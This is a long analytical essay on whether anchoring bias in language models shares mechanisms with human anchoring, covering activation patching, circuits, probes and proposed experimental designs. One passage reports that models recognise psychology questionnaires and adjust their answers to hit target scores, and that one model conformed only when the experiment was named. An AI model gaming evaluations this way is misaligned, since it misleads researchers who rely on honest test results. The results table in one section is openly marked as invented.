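An image contains no text token to repeat, so Qwen3-VL-8B must have read the number into some internal form and then written it out. An effect from an image therefore rules out only the simplest kind of copying, in which the model repeats a token from the text of its prompt.

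### The anchor's position in the prompt

*Bias by Necessity* argues that anchoring is unavoidable in models that process text in order. These models use *causal masking*, which lets each token draw only on the tokens before it. If an anchor comes before a question, the model's internal state at the question contains some information from the anchor, because attention gives the anchor a weight above zero. The paper concludes that the answer must also carry information about the anchor.

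That last step does not follow, because later computations can cancel or discard what attention has passed on. Even if it did, the theorem would not establish anchoring, which the paper defines as an estimate that rises with the anchor. The theorem would show only that the answer depends on the anchor in some way, which would be true even if the answer moved away from the anchor or some probability changed by one in a million. Causal masking isn't essential to the argument, since a model that reads in both directions would also use the anchor.

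The paper's estimate of the minimum influence is too high to be possible in an experiment with two anchors. The paper multiplies 32 layers by an average attention of 0.05 and by 2 nats, a unit of information, to get 3.2 nats. A choice between two equally likely anchors contains only about 0.69 nats, and an answer cannot reveal more about the anchor than that. The paper describes its figure as a rough estimate, but it is more than four times the possible maximum.

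A second theorem concerns *primacy*, the advantage of information that comes early. It relies on the claim that earlier tokens always receive more total attention because more tokens come after them. The proof works only if later tokens attend equally to the two positions being compared, which they may not. For example, tokens in a question might give a weight of 0.3 to the sentence just before the question and 0.02 to the first sentence.

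The experiments are more useful than the proofs. The anchor appeared in each of eight positions in an eight-sentence text, and its average effect across 12 models was largest in the first position and declined from there. This suggests that position mattered in those models, all of which are now old. It also counts against the idea that models mostly copy the last number they read. But the theorem about anchoring predicts only that the anchor has some influence, so a decline with position does not confirm it.

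The paper also reports an experiment on 289 people, who saw the anchor either before or after some background information. Anchoring was stronger when the anchor came first. The theory predicted an effect size between 0.35 and 0.55, and the paper reports 0.52, but its means (0.51 and 0.68) and standard deviations (0.20 and 0.23) give about 0.79, which is outside the predicted range. The prediction was also not very informative, because the formula gives about 0.05 before the researchers multiply it by a constant taken from earlier human studies. Selective accessibility could also explain the result, if people who have seen the anchor notice background facts that fit it.

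### What copying would mean for the human accounts

If a model often repeats implausible anchors exactly, and its other answers have the same distribution as without an anchor, none of the three main human accounts describes what it does in that procedure. An adjusting model would move away from an implausible anchor until it reached its plausible range. Under selective accessibility, the anchor would shift the other answers by changing the knowledge behind them. Scale distortion would also shift them, because it affects how the model uses the whole scale.

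Numeric priming is the human account closest to copying in models, but the process differs. In people, priming depends on how much attention they paid to the number, and it is supposed to also make nearby numbers more likely. Copying in models works on tokens, so an anchor of 2150 can favour an answer of 21.

A model may also copy the anchor in some runs and respond to it differently in others. Experimenters can estimate how much copying contributes by removing exact repeats and recalculating the index. If the index falls from 0.40 to 0.25, exact copying does not explain the remaining 0.25, though partial copying of digits could still contribute. Results from one procedure may not hold for another, because a model that only copies when given a bare anchor might draw on different knowledge after a comparative question.

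## What the inside of the model shows

Researchers with access to a model's internal values can change them directly and record how the answer changes. Two studies have used this method to trace how an anchor reaches a model's answer. A third has measured how much the anchor contributes to the answer's probability. None of the three tests the human theories against each other.

### Patching one anchored prompt and its control

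A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, its *activations*, and updates the list in a series of layers. In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a *feed-forward network* then processes each token's list separately. The model predicts the next token from the final layer's activations for the last token.

*Activation patching* compares two prompts that differ in one respect. In one pair that Owusu and colleagues used, the correct answer is 27 days. The anchored prompt begins with a sentence about a slot machine and the number 49, which is the high anchor. In the control prompt, a string of Xs with the same token count replaces the 49, so every later word has the same position in both prompts.

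The experimenter runs the anchored and control prompts and saves the activations from each. They then rerun the control prompt, replacing the activations at one place, such as the last token in layer 10, with those from the anchored run. If the answer moves toward 49, the activations at that place carry part of the anchor's influence. The experimenter can also put control activations into the anchored run and check whether the effect shrinks.

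Researchers use *circuit localization* to find a small set of connections that together account for most of an effect. A model has too many connections to patch one by one, so they estimate each connection's contribution by multiplying how much its value differs between the two prompts by how sensitive the answer is to that value. The highest-scoring connections form the *circuit*. Researchers then patch all the other connections at once and check how much of the effect the circuit accounts for.

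### Anchor tokens in the early layers

In *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, Huang and colleagues applied causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They randomly drew six comparative items and four bare-anchor items from those that had counted as anchored.

The researchers compared an anchored prompt with a noisy version of the same prompt, rather than with a control. They added random noise to the important tokens, including the anchor, the words "higher" and "lower", and the subject of each question. In further runs, they restored the original activations of one token in one layer and measured how far the answer probabilities returned to their original values.

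On the comparative items, restoring the anchor or the words "higher" and "lower" made a clear difference only before the middle layers. These tokens did not clearly matter more than the subject of the second question, and the model's own reply to the comparative question hardly mattered. Bare anchors mattered less than the subject of the question and rarely mattered in the later layers. Huang and colleagues concluded that anchoring is a shallow form of selective accessibility.

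The fading in later layers shows roughly when information about the anchor leaves the anchor's position, but not that anchoring finishes early. The model predicts its answer from the last token, so the anchor's activations can affect the answer only through attention in later layers. Once attention has passed the information on, restoring those activations makes little difference, even if the model is still using the information elsewhere.

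Causal tracing also picks up any influence on the answer, whether or not it pulls the answer toward the anchor. The words "higher" and "lower" appear in the question with both anchors, so their importance cannot explain why the high and low anchors lead to different answers. The finding about the model's own reply is more useful, because it is some evidence against the idea that a model keeps its estimate consistent with that reply, though it comes from only six items.

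### One circuit for low and high anchors

Owusu and colleagues used matched prompts for all 100 questions to isolate the effect of the number. Each question had nine lettered answer options, including the correct value and both anchors. They tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

A model gives each possible next token a score, or *logit*, before software converts the scores into probabilities. Owusu and colleagues measured the difference between two of these scores:

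m = logit of the correct option − logit of the anchor option

A fall in m means the anchor option has become more likely relative to the correct option. After low anchors, m fell by an average of 1.28 in base Qwen, which reduces the odds of the correct option over the anchor option to about 28% of their previous value.

To test a circuit, they ran the control prompt but replaced everything outside the circuit with activations from the anchored run. *Recovery* is the fraction of the two prompts' gap in m that the circuit preserves. For example, if m is 2.0 for the control prompt, 1.0 for the anchored prompt and 1.9 in the test, recovery is 0.9. They repeated this with circuits that kept between 0.1% and 100% of the connections, and used the area under the resulting curve as an overall score.

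The table gives the results of their best method, with the figure for low anchors first and the figure for high anchors second.

| Model | Change in m | Overall recovery score | Recovery with 5% of connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −1.28, −2.29 | 0.971, 0.965 | 0.917, 0.998 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | −3.69, −7.10 | 0.962, 0.966 | 0.890, 1.066 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.12, −0.31 | 0.936, 0.971 | 0.678, 0.856 |
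| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −0.78, −1.41 | 0.915, 0.953 | 0.408, 0.864 |

The overall score was above 0.91 in every case. Methods that ranked whole components instead of the connections between them scored between 0.36 and 0.71, so the effect seems to depend more on particular connections than on a few "biased" components.

A ranking can have a high overall score even when a very small circuit is not enough. For example, a ranking that recovered nothing with 5% of the connections and everything from 10% upward would still score about 0.93. The last column is a better guide to small circuits, and its figures vary much more.

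The fall in m is also an imperfect measure of anchoring. For high anchors, its correlation across questions with the shift in the average answer was 0.75 in base Llama but only 0.18 in the instruction-tuned version.

Low and high anchors seem to use largely the same circuit. When each circuit contained 5% of the connections, the two shared 66% to 71% of their connections, whereas two random sets of that size would share about 5%. A circuit found with high anchors also worked for low anchors, and vice versa, scoring 0.93 to 0.98 overall, compared with 0.25 to 0.33 for random sets of connections.

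The base and instruction-tuned versions of a model shared almost as many connections (64% to 66%), but small circuits transferred between them less reliably. In base Qwen, a circuit with 5% of the connections recovered 0.917 of the low-anchor effect when it came from the base model itself, but only 0.291 when it came from the instruction-tuned version. Individual figures like these are probably noisy. For example, instruction-tuned Llama recovered 0.408 of the low-anchor effect with the circuit found for low anchors, but 0.807 with the one found for high anchors.

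In the Llama models, the influential connections mostly began in the earlier layers and became much rarer after the middle, whereas in the Qwen models they were more common in the middle and later layers. The Llama result fits the causal tracing by Huang and colleagues, who used the same instruction-tuned Llama model, but the Qwen result shows that anchoring is not "shallow" in every model.

### The anchor's contribution to each answer

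Valencia-Clavijo's *Anchors in the Machine* studied prompts and answer probabilities rather than activations. It tested six small models that are now old, including GPT-2, Llama-2-7B and GPT-Neo-125M. Each prompt had four fields: an opening scene, a comparative question, a request for an estimate, and the anchor.

Valencia-Clavijo ran all 16 possible combinations of the four fields. For each answer from 0% to 100%, the anchor's *Banzhaf value* is the average change in that answer's log probability from adding the anchor to each of the eight combinations of the other three fields.

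Higher anchors usually raised the average answer. With anchors of 10 and 65, the typical rise was 7.17 percentage points, compared with 20 points for people in the 1974 experiment. But the Banzhaf values often did not move in the same direction as the answers. In GPT-Neo-125M, the high anchor raised the average answer in all ten variations of the prompt, yet its mean Banzhaf value was lower than the low anchor's in eight of them.

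This mismatch can arise because the mean Banzhaf value covers all 101 possible answers. Suppose an anchor of 65 adds 1 to the log probability of every answer above 50% and subtracts 1 from that of every answer below 50%. The model's answers would shift strongly upward, but the mean would be zero. An anchor could also raise the mean by making every percentage more likely as a continuation of the text, without favouring the high ones. The mean is therefore a poor measure of the pull toward an anchor.

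Valencia-Clavijo does not claim to have found an internal mechanism, and says the results do not imply that models reproduce the processes behind human anchoring.

### Why a pathway fits every account

In every human theory of anchoring, information about the anchor somehow reaches the answer, so every theory predicts that patching will find a pathway. Suppose that patching one connection raises a model's answer from 30 days to 40. The result would be the same whether that connection carried knowledge that the comparison brought up, a change in how the model turns its estimate into a number, or just the digits of the anchor.

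The shared circuit for low and high anchors doesn't narrow down which theory fits, because a connection that copies numbers would copy 15 as readily as 49. A process that retrieves knowledge or rescales answers could also work in both directions.

The multiple-choice format makes copying especially hard to rule out, because the anchor appears in both the slot machine sentence and the options. A model could favour an option just because it repeats an earlier number, and this would affect m, which compares the correct option with the exact anchor.

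The depth of a pathway is also not a reliable guide to what it does. *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2024) cites evidence that models do arithmetic in their middle and later layers and convert the result into output tokens in the last ones. But layers that do one job in arithmetic may do another in estimation, and either Llama's early pathway or Qwen's later one could carry a copied number. Their depths therefore don't establish that Llama's pathway retrieves knowledge and Qwen's rescales the answer.

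Comparing the anchoring circuit with a circuit for pure copying would tell researchers more. To find the copying circuit, they could, for example, keep the same nine options but ask which number the slot machine stopped on. *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models* (2023) made a similar comparison between arithmetic and retrieving a number from the prompt. In the model GPT-J, the late feed-forward networks at the last token accounted for only 8.7% of the measured effect in the retrieval task, a smaller share than in arithmetic. If the anchoring and copying circuits overlapped little, copying would be an unlikely explanation for anchoring. A large overlap would be less informative, because a model must read the anchor under any account.

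### Separating the belief from the report

A more direct experiment would test whether the anchor changes the model's internal representation of the target's size (the *belief*) or only the step that turns that representation into an answer (the *report*). Selective accessibility predicts a change in the belief, while scale distortion predicts a change in the report.

The first step is to find the belief, and Heinzerling and Inui (2024) describe a method for this in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*. For each of six properties, such as birth year and population, they asked a model about 1,000 people or places. They saved the activations for the last token of each name and used a regression, called a *probe*, to find *directions*, or weighted combinations of activations, that predicted the model's answers. Seven directions explained 91% of the variation in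 the birth years given by Llama 2 13B.

They then edited the activations along these directions to check that the directions affected the answers. The model's normal answer for the philosopher Karl Popper's birth year was 1902, but larger edits produced later years, including 1929 and 1957. The edits also changed its answer for the population of Zittau, a town in Germany.

Zittau can also serve as an example for anchoring. The prompt would be "Is the population of Zittau higher or lower than 80,000? What is the population of Zittau?" A second version would replace 80,000 with 20,000. Suppose the model answers 60,000 after the high anchor and 30,000 after the low one. The experimenter measures the internal population at the second mention of Zittau, because the first comes before the anchor and so cannot contain information about it.

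The experimenter then swaps the internal population between the two runs and leaves everything else unchanged:

| Anchor in the prompt | Source of the internal population | Answer if the anchor changes only the belief | Answer if the anchor changes only the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | Same run | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| 20,000 | Run with 80,000 | 60,000 | 30,000 |
| 80,000 | Run with 20,000 | 30,000 | 60,000 |
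| 80,000 | Same run | 60,000 | 60,000 |

The second row patches only the belief. The third row patches everything else, so it shows how much the anchor affects the answer by other routes. Answers of 40,000 in the second row and 50,000 in the third row would suggest that one third of the effect passes through the belief and the rest through the report.

These swaps cannot distinguish scale distortion from adjustment or copying, because none of the three requires a changed belief about Zittau. A further patch could distinguish them by inserting the model's internal representation of another place's population into both runs, so that the model has the same belief after either anchor. The experimenter could use a town of 40,000 people in one test and a city of a million in another.

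| Account | Internal population of Zittau after 80,000, compared with 20,000 | Answers when both runs have the same inserted population |
|---|---|---|
| Selective accessibility | Higher | Same after either anchor |
| Scale distortion | Same | Higher after 80,000, for both the town and the city |
| Adjustment | Same | Higher after 80,000 for the town, but not for the city |
| Numeric priming or copying | Same | More answers at or near the anchor, for both the town and the city |

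The adjustment theory makes a different prediction for the city because both anchors are far below a million. A model that starts from either anchor would adjust upward and stop at the lower edge of its plausible range, so it would give the same answer in both cases. If the adjustment happens inside the network, the model's working estimate at the last token should also start near the anchor and move away from it over successive layers.

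A higher internal estimate of the population would not by itself establish selective accessibility, because a model that treats the anchor as a hint might also change its belief. The experimenter would still need to vary the source's reliability, or test whether the facts the model retrieves can produce the effect without the anchor.

### How the patching experiment could mislead

The probe might pick up the anchor rather than the town's population. *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say* (2026) found that a simple probe could recover the size of a written number from a model's activations, almost perfectly in some datasets. If attention has brought the number 80,000 to the token "Zittau", a population probe may give a higher value even though the model's belief about the population has not changed. Patching would then transfer the anchor, and copying would look like a changed belief.

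One check is to keep the comparison about Zittau but ask for the population of a different town. If the population that the probe reads for that town rises as much as Zittau's did, the probe is probably detecting the number in the prompt. The two anchors should also have the same number of digits, because *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) reports that activations reflect a number's digit count as well as its size.

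The closest existing experiment, in *Interpreting Multi-Attribute Confounding through Numerical Attributes in Large Language Models* (2025), has this problem. Takagi, Minegishi and colleagues placed up to eight answered questions about other people or places before the target question. When the answers in these examples were larger, the probe's value for the target and the model's answer both tended to be higher. The probe's value was more closely related to the examples than to the model's answer, especially in larger models.

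This might mean that irrelevant numbers shift a model's belief and that larger models correct for the shift before answering. But the probe may instead have detected the numbers in the examples, and Takagi and colleagues did not test this by patching. They also found that different properties share directions. A probe trained on the year people started work predicted their birth years better than one trained on birth years, so a patch meant for a town's population might also change its area.

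A probe can also predict a property well from a direction that the model does not use. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) showed this in *Pretty Linear Liars* with birth years in Llama-2-7B. They swapped values between prompts about people born in different decades, then measured the squared error between the model's new answer and the correct decade for the person the value came from. With an ordinary regression probe, the error was 13.7, the same as without a swap. Adding a penalty that kept the probe from relying on activations that hardly vary reduced the error to 7.1.

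In the Zittau experiment, a direction with no effect would make the belief patch fail, which would wrongly favour the accounts in which anchoring changes the report. Emneby and colleagues recommend choosing the penalty by the effect of the intervention rather than by how well the probe predicts. The experimenter should also swap values between two unanchored towns of different sizes. If this swap changes the answer by only half as much as it should, a belief patch that reproduces half of the anchoring effect would be consistent with the belief carrying all of it.

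The opposite error occurs when a patch works by activating a route the model does not normally use. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) describes an example from Makelov and colleagues in which patching one direction reduced the difference between two answers' scores by 46.7%, although patching the whole component changed it by only 8%. An experimenter can look for this error by comparing the two kinds of patch at the same place. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) notes that researchers disagree about how often it occurs in practice.

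Swapping activations between real prompts is safer than pushing them along a direction by an arbitrary amount. In Heinzerling and Inui's experiment, a fairly small push changed the model's answer for the population of Zittau from 40,000 to 1.3 billion. But even an activation from a real prompt may not fit a new one, and a model may have several pathways that perform the same function. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore recommends patching unrelated activations as a control and repeating the test on new kinds of prompt. With anchoring, then, a single failed patch is not enough to rule out that the anchor changed the model's belief.

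## What would count as a shared mechanism

"Human-like anchoring" in a language model could mean any of four things. The weakest claim is that the model's estimates move toward the anchor, as people's do. A stronger claim is that this effect appears and disappears under the same conditions as in people. A still stronger claim is that people and models go through the same intermediate steps between reading the anchor and giving an estimate. The strongest claim is that the same kind of physical parts carry out those steps.

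### Marr's levels and the claim about steps

The neuroscientist David Marr proposed three levels for explaining a system that processes information, and *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies them to language models. The *computational* level describes the problem the system solves and the ideal solution. The *algorithmic* level describes the representations and processes the system uses to approximate that solution. The *implementation* level describes how physical parts carry out those processes. Ku and colleagues compare this to flight, where every bird faces the same aerodynamic problem but different species solve it with different patterns of flapping and soaring.

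The theory that people treat the anchor as information is a computational-level explanation. It specifies how far an anchor should move an estimate, but not how a person or a model works that out. Adjustment, selective accessibility and scale distortion are algorithmic-level explanations, because each describes a process that leads from the anchor to the answer.

The claim about physical parts is false, since brains have neurons and language models run on computer chips. Researchers still sometimes compare the two at this level. Binz and colleagues trained a language model called Centaur on people's answers in psychology experiments, and reported that its internal representations became more similar to human brain activity. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) objects that this similarity is only a correlation, which could arise because Centaur and the people dealt with the same tasks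 and descriptions.

The question is therefore whether people and models go through the same steps, and the answer depends on the level of detail, which has to be stated. Every system that anchors shares the steps "read the number, then answer", while no two people share the same steps if every passing thought is included. A useful level is the one the theory uses, such as selective accessibility's two steps of retrieving knowledge and then estimating from it.

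### From matching behaviour to matching mechanism

Studies seldom spell out how they get from similar behaviour to a similar mechanism. Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, reconstruct the argument from published work that uses neural networks to explain the brain. For anchoring, it would run as follows:

1. If a model's answers match people's answers, the model does what people do.
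2. The model's answers match people's answers.
3. Therefore, the model does what people do.

The argument is valid, but its first premise is false. Guest and Martin give the example of two clocks that look identical and show the same time, although one runs on clockwork and the other is digital. Opening the clockwork one would not show how the digital one works. *Why Linguistics Will Thrive in the 21st Century* (2023) repeats an example from Rosa Cao of Stanford, in which two students pass an exam, one by understanding the material and the other by cheating.

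Guest and Martin argue that the first premise is backwards. The reasonable version is that if a model does what people do, its answers will match theirs. But the conclusion does not follow from this corrected premise, because a match could have another cause. Drawing the conclusion anyway is a fallacy called *affirming the consequent*.

A match can still be evidence, and it is stronger evidence the less likely the result would be under rival explanations. Suppose a result has an 80% probability under selective accessibility. If it also has an 80% probability under copying, it doesn't favour either explanation. If its probability under copying is only 10%, it multiplies the odds of selective accessibility over copying by eight.

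The standard anchoring effect is weak evidence of a shared mechanism because every account predicts it. A more specific pattern would be stronger evidence, such as the one-sided effect on summer temperatures that *Overlap of accessible information undermines the anchoring effect* derived from selective accessibility. If a language model showed this pattern, copying would be a poor explanation.

Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026), in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science*, similarly argue that a model can match people well on average and still fail in the few conditions that psychologists designed to separate their theories. Shah and colleagues also stress that every comparison relies on a *linking hypothesis*, an assumption about which model output corresponds to which human measure. For example, a researcher might treat the number of reasoning tokens as equivalent to a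 person's response time. Whether a model looks human may depend on which assumption the researcher makes.

### Whether a difference in behaviour shows a different mechanism

Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, hold that similar behaviour does not imply a shared mechanism, but different behaviour does imply different mechanisms. They tested a theory by Bordalo and colleagues about how context affects people's choices. According to this theory, someone shopping in an organic farm store sees jam as a treat, pays more attention to quality and less to price, and so picks the expensive jar. In a convenience store, the same person sees jam as a staple and does the reverse.

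Sun and colleagues gave 12 language models choices between a standard and a premium product. Before each choice, a sentence suggested either a treat or a practical purchase. On average, the models were more than twice as likely to choose the premium product after the first kind of sentence, as the theory predicts for people. By slightly varying prices and descriptions, the researchers then measured how much weight ten of the models gave to price and quality. The models could shift these weights in the human direction for both, for one, or for neither:

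| Change in the weights after a "treat" sentence | Share of 50 combinations of model and type of sentence |
|---|---|
| Human direction for both price and quality | 26% |
| Human direction for only one of them | 62% |
| Opposite direction for both | 12% |

If each weight had moved up or down at random, both would have moved in the human direction in about 25% of the combinations. So the models made the predicted choices, but mostly without the change in attention that is supposed to produce them. An experimenter who recorded only the choices would have missed this. Sun and colleagues conclude that the models' decision mechanisms differ from those of humans.

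This conclusion also assumes that the theory is right about people. Sun and colleagues did not run the same questions on a human sample, so they compared the models only with a theory and earlier studies. The conclusion further assumes that the test measures the same thing in a model as in a person. When a prediction fails, the supposed mechanism or either of these assumptions may be wrong.

A badly adapted test can by itself produce differences between models and humans. One experiment in Bose's study of classic psychological effects tested for *false consensus*, people's tendency to overestimate how many others share their preferences. The model stated a preference and estimated how many respondents shared it, but the respondents were repeated runs of the same model, which mostly agreed with each other. Its estimates were 3.8 to 18.5 percentage points too low, the reverse of the human effect.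 Bose attributes this to the test, because the estimates would have been reasonable for a group of people.

Models may also get less help than people do. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe a study by Lakretz and colleagues in which people handled nested sentences better than language models. The people had received instructions, practice and feedback, while the models had received none of these. When Lampinen added a few examples to the prompt, models did as well as people or better.

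A model's preference for common numbers could hide an anchoring effect. Ku and colleagues report that when the older model GPT-4 counted the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% when it was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in text. A model like this might answer 30 after both a low and a high anchor, even if its internal estimate had moved from 29 to 31.

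The same mechanism can also produce effects of different sizes. Suppose two subjects each estimate the height of a redwood twice, once from an anchor of 1,000 feet and once from 85 feet, and stop adjusting at the first height they find plausible. One finds 200 to 400 feet plausible, and the other 290 to 310. The first subject's two answers will differ by 200 feet and the second's by 20, which gives anchoring indices of about 0.22 and 0.02. A model whose index is far from the human one may therefore still use the human process with better knowledge.

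Sun and colleagues are right that a failed prediction in a sound test counts against a mechanism, whereas a successful one cannot prove it, but in practice this asymmetry is smaller than their wording suggests. A difference in direction between the model and people is strong evidence of different mechanisms if the test works on people and the model demonstrably interprets it correctly, while a difference in size alone is weak evidence.

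### The imitation problem

Language models learn from text that people wrote, so they can reproduce the pattern of human answers without the process behind it. They can do this even without memorising the 1974 experiment, because training text contains many estimates that people made after seeing a number, such as valuations that follow an asking price. A model that predicts such text well will predict numbers close to the anchor.

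Centaur is an extreme case, because Binz and colleagues trained it to match people's answers in experiments. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* argues that Centaur's close fit to human behaviour is therefore unsurprising, and that this kind of training rewards a model for matching human behaviour, not for sharing the mechanism behind it. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) found that Centaur and other models did not consistently follow people's answers to reworded moral scenarios.

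Models can also recognise a test and give the expected result. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) examined 21 models and found that they could recall items from well-known personality questionnaires, score them, and adjust their answers to reach a target score.

Bose found an example with Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, in which people judge the length of lines after hearing several others give the same wrong answer. The model gpt-oss-120B went along with the group in 83.3% of trials when the prompt named the experiment, and never when it didn't. The apparent conformity of another model, Llama 3.3 70B, depended on the familiar materials. It conformed in 46.2% of trials when told to be agreeable and given the named experiment, but in only 3.8% when invented symbols replaced the lines.

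In the same study, however, naming anchoring made almost no difference. Recognition is also less of a problem in some other collections of experiments. *CogGym* (2026), which runs published psychology experiments on models, found that commercial models could give the exact title of the source study in only 3.26% of cases. It also found that recognising the study did not seem to affect how well a model matched people. But a model may know a finding without knowing the article's title.

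Imitation describes how a model acquired a behaviour, but not what the model now does to produce it. Training on anchored estimates could even lead a model to retrieve knowledge that fits the anchor, if this helped it predict what people write. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) points out that people rely heavily on imitation too, even in creative work. Imitation would make a model's answers similar to people's whatever steps produced them, so similar answers alone are not enough to establish a shared mechanism.

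### Controls for imitation

*Deflating Deflationism* says that the best way to rule out memorised answers is to write new questions, and that small variations on a known task may not be new enough. Replacing the African countries in the 1974 question with South American ones would remove the memorised figure, but the experiment would still be recognisable.

A model can't have learned the value of an invented quantity, but if it has no relevant information, it can sensibly use the anchor, as with Bose's invented commodities. The experimenter should therefore invent a quantity about which the model has partial information. One example is the average price of a used delivery van in a town that doesn't exist, which the model can only estimate from rough information about what used vans cost. Adding facts about the town or the vans to the prompt would narrow the range of plausible prices, so the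 experimenter can vary how much information the model has.

New content does not remove everything a model may have learned about an experiment. In the *framing effect*, people avoid risk when a choice mentions gains and accept it when the same choice mentions losses. In Bose's study, naming the framing effect produced an effect of 0.62 with the textbook scenario and 0.79 with an invented one. The model may have learned in general terms what such an experiment is supposed to show. Bose suggests naming the wrong effect as a further control. If a model is told that it is in a framing study but still anchors as usual, it is probably not acting out what it knows about anchoring.

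Unpublished variants help more when they change the structure of the experiment rather than just its wording. If nobody has published the human result for a condition, a model cannot have memorised it. The experimenter can test people on the condition at the same time as the model and keep their answers private until the model has finished.

A separate run could also ask the model what most people would answer after seeing the anchor. If the model predicts a much smaller shift than its own answers show, it is less likely to be giving the answers it predicts for people. Such a gap is possible, since Ku and colleagues report that language models predict people will choose between gambles more rationally than people actually do. This control is imperfect, because a model may have learned patterns from human text that it cannot describe when asked.

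### One experiment for all the accounts

One experiment can combine the tests for the separate accounts. For example, a model could be asked to estimate the average price of a used delivery van in an invented town called Korvath. Suppose that without an anchor, its answers mostly fall between 6,000 and 24,000 euros. The low and high anchors, 8,150 and 20,350 euros, are plausible prices but unlikely to come up by chance. A third anchor, 93,700 euros, is implausible and is used only to test whether the model repeats the anchor exactly.

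In the standard condition, the model says whether the average van costs more or less than the anchor and then estimates the price. The other conditions each change one thing:

- **Source:** the prompt describes the anchor as random or as coming from a reliable price guide.
- **Other target:** the comparison is about a used tractor in Korvath, but the estimate is still about the van.
- **Object choice:** the model picks which of several objects, such as a motorcycle or a small boat, costs about as much as the van.
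- **Kilometres:** the model estimates how far the average used van there has been driven.
- **Facts only:** the model lists facts about the vans after the comparison, without numbers, and a new run receives only those facts.

Before the main runs, the experimenter checks that the model's unanchored answers vary and that the model associates higher used-van prices with lower mileage. The experimenter records any objection that Korvath does not exist as a separate outcome rather than discarding it.

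The table gives each account's prediction for answers after the high anchor compared with the low one, except in the row on exact repeats.

| Condition or measure | Adjustment | Selective accessibility | Scale distortion | Numeric priming | Updating on information | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Higher | Higher | Higher | Higher | Higher | Higher |
| Exact repeats of the anchor | Many if it is plausible, none if not | Few | Few | Few, but many nearby numbers | Few | Many, plausible or not |
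| Source | Higher with both | Higher with both | Higher with both | Higher with both | Higher only with the price guide | Higher with both |
| Other target | No difference | No difference | Higher | Higher | Little or no difference | Higher |
| Object choice | No difference | More expensive object | No difference | No difference | More expensive object | No difference |
| Kilometres | No difference | Fewer | No difference | More | Fewer | More |
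| Facts only | No difference | Higher | No difference | No difference | Possibly higher | No difference |

Any two accounts differ in at least one row. Selective accessibility and updating on information are the hardest to tell apart, because in both the anchor changes what the subject believes about the van. Only the source separates them clearly. The "facts only" condition helps less, since a model that has taken the anchor as a hint may then list facts that fit its new belief.

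The predictions for object choice assume that the model does not first work out a price in euros. If it did, adjustment, scale distortion and copying could affect the choice too. The experimenter would also need many items like the van, perhaps 50 or more, because a single question may have peculiarities that no theory covers.

### Two invented results

The figures in this table are invented to show how a researcher might read the results. Nobody has run the experiment. "People" stands for a human sample that answered the same questions. In the human "facts only" condition, one group lists the facts and another uses them to estimate the price.

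| Measure (all figures invented) | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring index, standard condition | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| Exact repeats, plausible anchors | 5% | 3% | 40% |
| Exact repeats, implausible anchor | 1% | 0% | 40% |
| Index, random anchor | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| Index, price guide | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Index, other target | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.39 |
| Rise in choices of the more expensive objects, in percentage points | 16 | 13 | 1 |
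| Difference in kilometres | −10% | −8% | +5% |
| Index, facts only | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.01 |

The rows other than the standard condition show that Model B copies the anchor. It repeats the number in 40% of its answers whether or not the number is plausible, and even when the number was about a tractor. A researcher who ran only the standard condition would conclude that Model B is the more human of the two, because its index there is almost the same as people's. Without the exact repeats, that index would be about zero. Copying also explains its estimates of distance. If it would otherwise answer 150,000 kilometres, repeating 20,350 or 8,150 in 40% of runs gives averages of 98,140 and 93,260, a difference of about 5%.

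Model A has a smaller index than people but responds like them in every condition. The anchor affects its choice of object, and its estimate of distance moves in the opposite direction from the number. In a run with no anchor, the facts it lists reproduce about two thirds of the effect (0.20 out of 0.31). This pattern favours selective accessibility. The gap between the price guide and the random source suggests that Model A also uses the anchor as information to some extent, as people do in this invented example.

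Model A's results would support the claim about the same conditions and part of the claim about the same steps. The "facts only" result is the best evidence for the steps, because the facts alone shifted the estimate. The objection that the model is imitating people is weaker here, since a model that imitates them by retrieving facts and then relying on them follows the steps the theory describes. Showing whether Model A also retrieves such facts when it answers with a single number would require activation patching.

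### What a human sample and a registered plan add

Most studies compare a model with published human figures from other questions and anchors. A matched human sample answers the same questions as the model, with the same anchors and wording. It also shows whether the test works. If people show no anchoring on the van question, a model's failure to show it means little. If people do not produce the pattern that selective accessibility predicts, a model that does produce it matches the theory but not people.

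A human sample also shows how close a match to expect. *CogGym* recruited 521 people to repeat 15 of its experiments. Their average answers matched the original participants' with a mean R² of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 0.62. The new participants used the same converted materials as the model, so poor human data or a faulty conversion probably doesn't explain the gap. Something in the materials could still hinder only models.

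Repeated runs of one model are not equivalent to a sample of people, because the runs show how random that model's answers are, whereas differences between people also reflect what each person knows. Shah and colleagues recommend trying to explain such variation rather than averaging it out.

Before running the combined experiment, the researchers would register the exact prompts, the prediction table and the results that would count against each account. This prevents them from choosing the interpretation after they see the results. Vaccaro cites a large replication project in psychology in which 97% of the original studies reported significant results, but only 36% of the replications did.

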